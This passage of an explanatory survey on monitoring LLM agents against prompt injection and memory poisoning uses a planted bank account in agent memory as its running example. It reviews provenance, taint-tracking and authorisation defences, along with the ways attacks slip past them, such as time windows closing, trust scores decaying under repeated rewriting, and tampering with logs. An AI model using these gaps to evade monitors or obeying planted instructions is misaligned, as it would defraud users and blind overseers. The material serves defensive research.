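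Adding the recipient to the rule didn't solve this. A rule based only on the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the organisation, and a rule that required both the recipient and the pattern still flagged 45%. Leong also tried a pattern that starts with a memory write, since an attack may use a logged tool to store the planted text even if the framework later retrieves it without logging the retrieval. In all 37 successful attacks that this rule flagged, the agent had stored the attacker's text. But the rule also flagged 66.7% of harmless cases.

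The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version reverses the main practical claim of the previous one. Leong no longer recommends the pattern even as a first filter, and has withdrawn a test on newer models and all claims to have met the 10% limit. A classifier built on the pattern had seemed to separate successful from failed attacks almost perfectly, but a lookup table of 22 feature combinations did equally well. On combinations absent from its training data, the classifier did no better than always predicting the more common class. The difference between logged and silent retrieval is easier to accept because it follows from what the log contains. The false-alarm rates still need testing on real office work.

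Leong notes that an operator can remove the blind spot by logging the framework's retrievals as separate spans, using operations OpenTelemetry already has. However, this doesn't reduce the false alarms. A framework that searches memory before every model call will leave a retrieval before every send, so every send will match the pattern. It is more useful to record which entry the framework inserted and where it came from. In the invoice example, only the source distinguishes M7 from an honest supplier's entry.

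### Who can change the log

If the log is unreliable, so are the correlator and every other check that depends on it. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores its log, an attacker could plant an instruction for it to delete span 2. The operator should therefore send the records to a separate service that accepts new records but doesn't let the agent edit or delete old ones.

A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. The service computes a code for each record $r_i$ from the record and the previous code:

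$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts end to end. Changing span 2 would change its code and all later ones, so an auditor who holds a copy of the latest code would notice. The copy must be somewhere that an attacker can't reach, or the attacker could recompute the whole chain.

The chain protects false records as well as true ones, so if the model itself fills in the source of M7 and wrongly writes "user preference", the log will preserve that mistake. It is safer for the surrounding program to fill in the source from the tool results it has handled. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes how a system produced a record from how well the record is protected against changes. It found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the 71 works it reviews. The review is a curated selection, so this could partly reflect which works it includes, but few developers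 of agent monitors seem to have tested what happens when someone interferes with the log.

### Sampling and retention

Operators often store only a sample of traces to save money. This works well enough for measuring speed or cost, but poorly for detecting slow attacks. If an operator keeps each trace with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of keeping both Monday's and Friday's is $p^2$. With 10% sampling, the log would contain the full invoice case only 1% of the time.

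Smarter sampling is hard because the decision often comes at the start of a trace. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port as fields that can be important at that moment, but none of them indicates that the agent is about to read a tampered web page. Some systems decide after a trace is complete, but Monday's trace would still look ordinary then. Datadog also points out that changing any setting of the Collector, OpenTelemetry's program for processing telemetry, restarts all of its parts and erases what the sampling component has gathered. OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal to restart only the parts that changed. A simpler solution is to keep every memory write, retrieval and high-stakes tool call, and to sample the rest.

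The record of a memory write should last at least as long as the entry and anything derived from it. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days and the agent first uses M7 after six weeks, the correlator will find an identifier with no matching record. The operator can prevent this by storing a short note of the author, source and date with the entry, which takes little storage. The operator can then delete the full text of the web page sooner, although an investigator would lose the evidence of what it contained.

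The law sets few requirements for what these records should contain. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. But the Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The required contents include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and even for high-risk agents, the Act doesn't specifically require a record of where a memory entry came from.

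### The privacy cost

The fields that are most useful for joining records are often the most private. Prompts, memory entries and tool arguments can contain bank details, health information or passwords, and copying them into a log creates a second place they can leak from. Copying also makes deletion harder, because an entry removed from the agent's memory remains in the log. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so an operator needs to justify how long it keeps such data in the log.

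OpenTelemetry makes capturing prompts and outputs optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Greptime (2026) notes that developers who use OpenTelemetry's recording tool for OpenAI's models have to switch this capture on. A log made with the default settings may therefore show the structure of both tasks without the text that explains them. Developers may also filter or shorten the messages, and a shortened copy of the web page could easily lose the account number.

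Operators can keep some of the content at lower risk. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes an optional event that stores inputs and outputs apart from the main trace, so an operator could restrict access to them and delete them sooner. Not every programming language supports such events yet. Datadog describes an accepted proposal that would let each field be marked with its sensitivity, so that software could remove private fields automatically. The operator still decides on access, redaction and retention, as Wang stresses.

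For exact values such as account numbers, the log can store a keyed hash, which is a code computed from the value and a secret key. The correlator can then match the account in span 8 to the one in M7 without access to the number. An ordinary hash would be weaker, since an attacker could hash all likely account numbers and compare the codes. The program also has to remove spaces and other formatting differences before hashing, because "12 34" and "1234" produce different codes. Hashing doesn't work for text whose meaning matters, because a check needs the original words to judge, for example, whether a stored "preference" is really an instruction from an outsider.

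## How events are linked across planning, memory and tools

One field in the log of the invoice theft lists the web page as the source of M7, the memory entry with the false account number. A monitor outside the agent can infer this link from timing and matching text, or the agent's own program can record it by labelling the page's text and keeping the label attached as the text moves. A checker can also compare the agent's actions with a separate statement of what the user authorised. Researchers have built systems of each type since 2025, but only some would stop the payment.

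### Inferring links from outside the agent

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to monitor agents without changing their code. It collects the text that passes between the agent and the model, copying it inside the agent's process just before encryption or just after decryption. It also records operating-system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. It collects both using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. To limit the volume, AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

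A correlator then links each model response to the events that followed. It uses process ancestry, so if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a download, the download counts as the agent's. It also links events that occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and later system calls that contain an argument from the response, such as a file name, web address or command. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, receives the linked events and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

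In the team's one test of an attack, an agent had to download and build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page, where hidden text made it read a system file of user accounts and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit the task. The other two cases were faults: a research agent that kept repeating a failed search, and six coding agents that blocked one another by locking files.

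Three cases are too few to estimate a hit rate, and the paper describes no harmless builds from which to estimate a false-alarm rate. Ordinary builds also fetch files and read system settings, so the second model might label some of them as attacks. Reducing 521 events to 37 makes the log easier to read but doesn't establish that the links are right. Zheng and colleagues' claim that their clues definitively establish causes is too strong, because two tool calls in the same half-second fall in the same window, and a command that starts a second late falls outside it.

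AgentSight's overhead is better established. The team timed Claude Code on three tasks, three times each. AgentSight slowed it by 3.4% when exploring a code repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling, an average of 2.9%. A different team later timed AgentSight on similar tasks and got the same average, but 2.5% for writing code, so the single-task figures are probably noisy. The second model runs separately from the agent, so these timings probably leave out most of its overhead.

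On the Friday of the invoice example, AgentSight would capture the whole prompt, including M7, even if the framework had inserted it silently. A monitor that reads only tool calls would miss M7. AgentSight would also link the model's instruction to pay with the connection to the bank. But it could not link Friday's events to Monday's, because the time window would have closed days earlier and the agent may be running as a new process. The system call for the connection contains the bank's network address, not the account number, so there is nothing to match. The second model would receive an ordinary payment to an account from memory.

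### Labels on files and connections

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to preserve links across such delays. It also uses eBPF, but it numbers each new prompt and labels the part of the agent that sent it with that number. Processes that the agent starts inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, as does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections pass labels on in a similar way. The link then depends on contact with the same file or connection, however much time has passed.

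Labels that spread by contact can cause dependency explosion, an old problem in which everything on a machine appears to depend on the attack. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new chain of events at each prompt and records only a cross-reference to the old chain. It also stops an older label from replacing a newer one and stops a label from one session from taking over another.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, the agent installed a scheduled job that later connected to an attacker's server from outside the agent's own processes. AgentLoupe traced the connection back through the script file to the conversation that produced the script. In the other, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that a later session read and followed, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. They argue that AgentSight would miss both links because of its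 time window and its restriction to the agent's descendant processes. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a side-by-side test of such cases to future work.

AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code by 4.5% when exploring a repository, 8.0% when writing code and 7.7% when compiling, averaged over five runs. Spreading the labels caused most of the delay. With that function switched off, compiling took no longer than it did without monitoring. The team says it hasn't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

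Whether AgentLoupe would help with the invoice depends on how the agent stores M7. If each memory entry were a separate file, Monday's label would stay on M7 and Friday's retrieval would pick it up. If all entries shared one database file, the label would apply to the whole store, and an honest supplier's payment would have the same link as the fraudulent one. A memory service on another machine would probably break the link, because AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the first machine's kernel. Following one entry through a shared store requires a label on the entry itself.

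### Taint labels that survive a memory store

Security engineers call such a mark a *taint label* when it identifies data from an untrusted or confidential source. These labels are straightforward to track in ordinary software. If a program copies a value from one variable to another, the tracker copies the label too.

A tracker can't follow data through a language model step by step. If it labels everything the model writes after reading one untrusted page, it soon runs into dependency explosion, where too much is labelled to tell what the page actually influenced. If it searches the output for the page's exact words, it misses paraphrases. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), hidden text on a web page tells a research agent to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its report. The report then includes the patient's diagnosis but none of the note's original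 sentences.

Text can also influence an action without appearing in it at all, as a memory entry saying "pay this supplier early" would.

In NeuroTaint, the system in the paper, the operator lists which tools return untrusted text and which tools are sensitive. When an untrusted tool returns text, NeuroTaint gives it a label with an identifier, the time and a confidence score. If the agent saves the text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with the entry. It writes its full graph of labels and events to disk at the end of each session and loads it at the start of the next. When the agent retrieves the entry, NeuroTaint restores the label but doesn't raise an alert. It runs its check when the agent calls a sensitive tool.

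NeuroTaint then compares the call's arguments with all the labelled text that could have reached them, starting with the cheapest test. It first looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text. Next it measures the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(\text{source}, \text{argument})|}{\min(|\text{source}|, |\text{argument}|)}.$$

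An overlap of 0.15 is enough for a match. If the measure counts single characters, an eight-digit account number needs only two digits in common with the page, so a match is weak evidence for short values. NeuroTaint then compares the meanings of the two texts using numerical representations of them. It also compares small sections of the source, because a short planted instruction could otherwise be missed in a long page.

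If all these tests fail, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would still have made this call if a neutral text had replaced the source. The published prompt has the model predict the answer to this counterfactual without rerunning the agent, so the result depends on the model's judgement.

The team wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half, untrusted text influences a sensitive call, and in the other half, both are present but unrelated. The comparison system is FIDES, which enforces rules about where labelled data may go.

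| Scenario | Cases | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the choice of action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other influence | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| No influence, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence, facts the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other cases without influence | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint has a hit rate of 93.5% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. It flagged every harmless case with a similar topic, so it apparently can't tell whether text came from a page or is merely about the same topic. The same team wrote the detector and the benchmark, but it fixed the labels before comparing the systems.

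The paper gives a similarity threshold of 0.60 for most comparisons of meaning, 0.85 for text from memory, and a stricter 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If this means that the harmless scenarios had a stricter threshold than the harmful ones, the reported false-alarm rate understates the rate in real use, where an operator can't know in advance which cases are harmless.

The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1 mini. When they ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's hit rate fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model refusing some harmful steps, which would leave NeuroTaint with nothing to detect. NeuroTaint analyzes finished runs. It takes about 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution and uses an average of 457 tokens for each counterfactual question.

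In the invoice example, NeuroTaint would restore the web page's label when the agent retrieved M7, find the account number in the transfer and report the whole path. As tested, though, it would do this after the money had been sent. It would also report a payment to an honest supplier whose account number came from the supplier's website. That report would be correct, because the page did influence the payment, but someone would still have to decide whether the influence was harmful.

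Cai and colleagues gave that decision to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which reviewed the 203 flagged cases, rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct reports. However, they instructed it to count a similar topic as a reason to call a case safe and to treat the benchmark's test markers as dangerous. It would probably do worse without these hints. In the invoice example, it would also need evidence that the new account was false, which the path alone doesn't provide.

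### Checking an entry's origin before a tool runs

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that anyone who can write to the memory store could change NeuroTaint's labels. Their system signs each entry together with its trust level and a list of its parents, the earlier entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Trust levels run from 0, for the user's own input, to 3, for outside material such as web pages. A new entry $c$ gets the level

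$$t(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} t(p),$$

where $p$ is a parent, $w(p,c)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. In words, an entry is as untrusted as the least trusted parent with a strong enough influence. If M7's parent is the web page, at level 3, then M7 is also at level 3, and so is any supplier profile that the agent later builds from it.

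The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. The rule then covers every recorded parent, but an entry can inherit a low trust level from text that didn't influence it. A language model can instead score each parent's influence, which reduces this problem but introduces the model's own errors.

A gate checks the trust levels before any sensitive tool runs. The operator decides which sources may supply each argument. For instance, the recipient of a transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside document. If a call breaks these rules, the gate can refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

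MemLineage would therefore stop Friday's invoice payment before the money left. If the company kept a register of approved supplier accounts and marked it as trusted, the gate could also correct the payment. However, MemLineage would also stop the first payment to an honest supplier whose account details came from the web. Asking the user is probably the best response in that case, since a phone call to the supplier would settle whether the account is right.

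The paper's main result is that MemLineage stopped three types of memory poisoning in scripted tests, where fixed text stood in for the model. It also let four harmless workflows proceed. All three attacks succeeded without a defence, and signatures alone stopped only one, because the agent had signed the harmful entry itself in the other two. Each result comes from one fixed sequence, so the tests confirm that the code follows its rules but don't measure how often it would stop a real attacker.

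The tests with live models are small. GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.4 mini went from 2 of 10 to none, and GPT-5.2 never attempted the call under any condition. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks against an agent they had deliberately made gullible. All six succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with one. The agent completed the user's original task in only two cases when the gate could only refuse, and in four when it could substitute trusted values. The team took those values from the benchmark's answer key, but a real company would need its own reliable source.

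Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries takes 0.7 milliseconds. These times don't include scoring influence, which requires an extra language model call for every write and would take far longer than the cryptography.

The main weakness is that an entry without a recorded parent counts as fully trusted. Parents are themselves memory entries, so if the program never stored the web page as one, M7 would have no parent and the payment would go through. The same happens if every link to an untrusted parent is too weak. In one scripted example, the influence score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. By the fifth, it is

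$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22,$$

which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the entry becomes trusted. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that the agent is likely to summarise many times. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocked one of the four harmless workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder that the user had saved directly.

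### Blocking by rule

MemLineage's gate is a form of information-flow control, an approach used in computer security since the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label, and anything computed from several pieces takes the most restrictive label among them. The system blocks any action that breaks a rule, such as "no untrusted data may set the recipient of a transfer".

The system blocks the transfer if the untrusted text could have influenced it, whereas an alert depends on an estimate of whether it did. This leaves no score to tune and no warning for an employee to overlook. If the labels and rules are correct, the forbidden transfer can't take place, however an attacker words the page.

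The difference also explains part of FIDES's poor result on the NeuroTaint benchmark, where it flagged 54% of the cases with influence and 53% of those without. FIDES treats a possible path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence, while the benchmark measures whether anything travelled along it. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of unsafe actions, FIDES caught 98.5% of cases and NeuroTaint 98.9%. FIDES's labels last for only one run, according to Ouyang and Hou, which is reflected in its result of 5 of 30 for influence across sessions. This limit matters more for the invoice, because M7 would come back on Friday without a label.

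Strict rules block harmless work. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. Under a rule that refused every sensitive action in such a prompt, the agent completed none of them. Under a rule applied to each argument separately, it completed nine, and the rule still blocked all the attackers' values. The remaining four failed because no trusted source could supply the missing value, as might often happen with a new supplier.

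### Comparing actions with what the user authorised

The systems described so far start from untrusted data and follow it forward. AuthGraph, presented in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), starts instead from the user's request. It builds one graph of what the agent did and another of what the user authorised, and looks for mismatches.

A language model builds the authorisation graph from only the user's request and the list of available tools. It never receives tool output, such as web pages or emails, so an attacker who controls that text can't influence the graph. The graph lists the expected tool calls in order and specifies where each important argument must come from. For example, if the user asks for a flight and a hotel, the flight code must come from the flight search.

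Another model builds the graph of actions from the agent's full record, including any planted text. Wang and colleagues accept that this text may mislead the model about why the agent took an action. To keep such errors out of the verdict, AuthGraph takes only the sequence of tool calls from the graph and looks up the arguments in the original tool outputs.

The comparison has three steps. Once the expected calls are complete, AuthGraph blocks any tool that the authorisation graph never listed. If an unexpected call comes earlier, a model judges whether it is a reasonable extra step. Finally, AuthGraph checks the source of each important argument. Suppose a tampered hotel listing recommends a flight code and the agent tries to book that flight. The booking tool is correct, but the code doesn't appear in the flight search results, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. If an exact search finds no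 match, a model decides whether the value could still have come from the permitted source. That model reads text an attacker may have written, which gives the attacker another way to influence the check.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios, and on the more open-ended AgentDyn. They compared it with CaMeL, which uses the user's request to set in advance how data may flow, and Progent, which applies programmable rules to each tool call. These are their results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024; the times are for AgentDojo tasks.

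| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% | 5.3 s |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 49.0 s |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% | 8.5 s |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% | 9.9 s |

On AgentDojo, AuthGraph stopped about 39 of every 40 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without the check on where arguments came from, 18% of attacks succeeded, so that check provided much of the protection. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for single tool calls, and the closest substitute is the drop in completed tasks. That drop was small with GPT-4o, but with the smaller GPT-4o mini, completion on AgentDyn fell from 50% to 37%. AuthGraph also used more than four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

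AuthGraph's advantage over simpler methods depends on the benchmark. SecAlign, which trains the model to prioritize the user's instructions, allowed 2% of attacks on AgentDojo and completed 76% of tasks, almost the same as AuthGraph. On AgentDyn, SecAlign allowed 9% of attacks, and AuthGraph's separate check made more of a difference.

AuthGraph would probably approve the invoice payment. On Friday, the user asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, so the authorisation graph would contain a memory lookup followed by a transfer to the account number it returns. The false number does come from that lookup. Wang and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method, since the source check passes if an attacker has corrupted the source that the task is supposed to use.

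AuthGraph has a better chance on Monday. The user asked for delivery terms, and saving a new bank account isn't part of that request. If the agent saves memories through a tool call, AuthGraph would detect an unexpected step and use a model to judge it. The model might still classify the step as a useful extra, because agents often save notes. If the framework saves memories automatically, AuthGraph has no tool call to compare.

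### Limits learned from legitimate runs

AuthGraph needs a new authorisation graph for every request. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) instead learns an agent's limits from its past behaviour. Most agents do a narrow job, so their legitimate runs resemble one another, and the approach relies on this similarity.

During each run, Agent-Sentry has the agent report where every tool argument came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. Agent-Sentry builds a provenance graph of the run from these reports. A classifier trained on earlier runs compares each proposed action with the usual patterns and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, Agent-Sentry checks the argument values against a list of known values and approves a value only if it is on the list and comes from a trusted source. A language model checks the remaining actions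 against the user's request.

On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded against the agent and allowed about 95% of harmless runs (the paper gives both 95.1% and 95.4%). On the paper's own larger benchmark, it blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of the agent's usefulness. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results are more relevant to the invoice example, because the employee there never gives an account number, whereas many requests in the larger benchmark state the sensitive values directly. The paper describes Agent-Sentry's delay as similar to Progent's. Wang and colleagues found that an agent using Progent took 1.61 times as long as an undefended one.

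A planted instruction could make the agent misreport its sources. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust the agent's reports about its sources on their own, which is one reason for the later checks.

The invoice payment would look normal to Agent-Sentry even if every report were accurate. The agent has paid many suppliers using account numbers from memory, and this payment follows the same pattern. If the classifier allows it, the list of known values is never checked. If it considers the payment ambiguous, the new account number won't be on the list, and the language model would have to decide whether to allow a payment that fits the user's request to pay the invoices. Training on recent runs could make things worse, because after the first successful theft, the false account may look established.

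### Tracing a harmful call backward

When the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, an investigator can trace the transfer back through M7 to the web page. NeuroTaint outputs such a path with the evidence for each link, so the investigator can distinguish an exact match, which is strong evidence, from a model's guess about what the agent would have done otherwise.

The investigator should then search forward from the page, because the agent may have copied the account number into a supplier profile or used it for other payments. Deleting M7 alone would leave those copies in place. Deleting it completely could also remove a link that a later investigation needs. MemLineage avoids this by keeping a record of the original entry in its log and adding a marker giving the reason for the deletion.

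## How separate scores are combined

Once a correlator has found the signals that belong to one course of action, it needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Suppose an agent has three checks, each of which either flags a session or stays silent, and one session in 1,000 is harmful. The rates in this example are invented:

| Check | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 30% | 2% |
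| Execution | 30% | 3% |
| Memory | 40% | 5% |

None of these checks is much use alone. Only about 1.5% of the sessions that the plan check flags are harmful, and the share is even lower for the other two.

Assume for now that the checks err independently within each class. Among harmful sessions, a hit by one check makes a hit by another no more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among harmless sessions. If the correlator raises an alarm whenever any check fires, it misses only the harmful sessions that all three checks miss, so its hit rate is

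$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.706.$$

Its false-alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.097.$$

Similar arithmetic gives the results for stricter rules. The counts are for a million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Alarm if | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
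| Any check fires | 70.6% | 9.7% | 706 | 96,833 | 0.7% |
| Two of three fire | 25.8% | 0.30% | 258 | 3,037 | 7.8% |
| All three fire | 3.6% | 0.003% | 36 | 30 | 55% |

Under the first rule, staff would open about 138 sessions for every harmful one they found. Under the last rule, more than half of the alarms would be real, but 964 of the 1,000 harmful sessions would go undetected.

### Weighing each verdict

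Counting votes gives each check equal weight, but an alert from the plan check is stronger evidence than one from the memory check. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears in harmful sessions than in harmless ones. For an alert, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The ratio is 15 for the plan check, 10 for the execution check and 8 for the memory check.

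If the checks err independently, the ratios multiply, so three alerts together have a ratio of 1,200. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the odds before any check has spoken, which are 1 to 999:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 15 \times 10 \times 8 \approx 1.2.$$

Odds of 1.2 to 1 are a probability of about 55%, the same figure as in the table.

Silence is evidence too. The memory check stays silent in 60% of harmful sessions and 95% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.63. With all the silences included, the eight possible patterns look like this:

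| Checks that fire | Share of harmful sessions | Share of harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.6% | 0.003% | 1,200 |
| Plan and execution | 5.4% | 0.057% | 95 |
| Plan and memory | 8.4% | 0.097% | 87 |
| Execution and memory | 8.4% | 0.147% | 57 |
| Plan only | 12.6% | 1.84% | 6.8 |
| Execution only | 12.6% | 2.79% | 4.5 |
| Memory only | 19.6% | 4.75% | 4.1 |
| None | 29.4% | 90.3% | 0.33 |

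The invoice theft belongs in the last row because all three checks passed it. When none of the checks raises an alarm, the odds of harm fall to about 1 in 3,000, so a correlator with only these verdicts would rate the theft as slightly safer than an average session. Combining scores cannot reveal a risk that affected none of them. To detect such a risk, the correlator needs the records behind the scores, such as the source of the account number.

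The table also shows how to choose the best rule. Suppose the operator can tolerate false alarms on 0.2% of harmless sessions. The best rule raises an alarm on the rows with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless session shares, starting at the top and stopping before the false alarms exceed that limit. The first three rows together contain 17.4% of harmful sessions and 0.157% of harmless ones, and adding the fourth would exceed the limit. The resulting rule is to raise an alarm if the plan check and at least one other check fire.

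Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. Let $s$ be everything the correlator receives about a session. Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the highest hit rate belongs to the rule that raises an alarm when

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} \ge \eta,$$

where the threshold $\eta$ depends on the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. (To use up the budget exactly, the rule may have to pick at random among sessions on the borderline. In the example, it would flag about 29% of the sessions in the fourth row.)

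Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the rule for sensors that each send only a yes or a no. If check $i$ has hit rate $h_i$ and false-alarm rate $f_i$, and the checks err independently within each class, the correlator raises an alarm when

$$\sum_{i \text{ fires}} \log \frac{h_i}{f_i} + \sum_{i \text{ silent}} \log \frac{1-h_i}{1-f_i} \ge \log \eta.$$

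This is a weighted vote. In the example, it ranks the patterns almost as a plain count would, because the three checks are about equally good. If the operator improved the plan check until it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, a plan alert alone would have a ratio of 137, while alerts from both other checks with no plan alert would have a ratio of 56. A majority vote would raise an alarm only in the second case, even though the first is stronger evidence.

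If the aim is to make as few errors as possible, the threshold $\eta$ is 999, and the correlator raises an alarm only when all three checks fire. This is a poor aim for a safety monitor because it gives a missed theft the same weight as an unnecessary review. If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, $\eta$ drops to about 10, and any two checks are enough to raise an alarm. If a miss is weighted more than about 240 times as heavily, one check is enough.

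Reducing a score to a verdict also discards information, because a session just below a check's threshold counts the same as one that scored zero. The correlator can use scores directly if it has data on how often each score occurs in harmful and harmless sessions. It can't simply add the scores, because 0.8 from one vendor's classifier may be much stronger evidence than 0.8 from another's, and neither is necessarily an 80% probability of harm. Both classifiers have to be calibrated on labelled sessions, including harmful ones, which are scarce.

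### When the checks raise false alarms together

Now suppose all three checks fire on 0.06% of harmless sessions instead of 0.003%. This could happen if the same harmless event triggers all of them. For example, when a company changes several suppliers at once, the agent makes an unusually long plan, saves many new accounts and sends money to recipients it has never paid before.

If the three checks still catch 3.6% of harmful sessions together, the ratio for three alerts falls from 1,200 to

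$$\frac{0.036}{0.0006} = 60,$$

and the share of those alarms that are correct falls from 55% to about 5.7%. In a million sessions, the operator would get 36 correct alarms and about 600 false ones. A correlator that went on multiplying 15, 10 and 8 would still report 55%.

An operator who tests the checks one at a time wouldn't notice this, because their separate false-alarm rates can stay at 2%, 3% and 5%. The order of the table can also change. If the three rows with exactly two alerts stay unchanged, three alerts are now weaker evidence than alerts from only the plan and execution checks, because a harmless event can set off all three checks at once.

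Neyman and Pearson's result still holds when the scores are dependent, but it applies to the true joint likelihood ratio, which is no longer the product of the separate ratios. Chair and Varshney's weights are based on independence and would rank the patterns wrongly. Overlapping false alarms do little harm to the "any check" rule, because they slightly reduce the number of sessions flagged, but the rule is weaker when the checks' misses overlap.

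The remedy is to count how often each combination of checks fires. In 10,000 harmless sessions, three independent checks would all fire together about 0.3 times on average, and these dependent ones about 6 times, so an operator with good logs would probably notice the dependence. Counting is harder for harmful sessions because there are fewer of them to count. With 50 known cases, the operator would expect all three checks to fire in fewer than two. Adding checks also makes counting harder, since ten checks have 1,024 possible combinations instead of eight.

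### Why rare harm limits every rule

Stefan Axelsson made the classic argument about rare events in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a computer system that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million are signs of an attack. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

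In general, with a base rate $\pi$, a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ matters most. Even if the two-of-three rule caught every harmful session, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct at its false-alarm rate of 0.30%. To make half of them correct at its actual hit rate, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a twelfth of its current level. Requiring several checks to agree is attractive because independent false-alarm rates multiply into very small numbers. Dependence between the checks does so much damage because it can make the combined false-alarm rate much higher.

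Another approach is to focus on sessions where harm is more common. Suppose one in 50 sessions that pay a new account is harmful. If the checks had the same error rates on those sessions, about 63% of the two-of-three rule's alarms would be correct. The rates would probably be different, though, because new accounts tend to set off false alarms.

Nobody knows the base rate for most agents, and attackers can change it. The base rate doesn't affect the likelihood ratios, so an operator can rank sessions for review without knowing it, but needs it to predict how much of the review will be wasted.

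### Rules tested on real attacks

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measures how different rules perform on attacks written by people. The attacks come from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Three of the game's defences are a search for forbidden words, a language model that reviews the exchange, and a long system prompt with detailed instructions. Every player who reached the final level had beaten each of these defences separately, but only 3% to 6% of them, depending on the chatbot's task, beat all three together.

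The team then resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences, leaving out prompts that a much weaker defence had already blocked. Each defence caught some attacks that the others missed. To measure the effect on legitimate use, the team also wrote 60 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to spell a phrase backwards for a treasure hunt. Blocking a prompt when any defence flagged it ("or") stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of the harmless prompts. Blocking it only when all three flagged it ("and") let through 99% of the harmless prompts but stopped only 15% of attacks.

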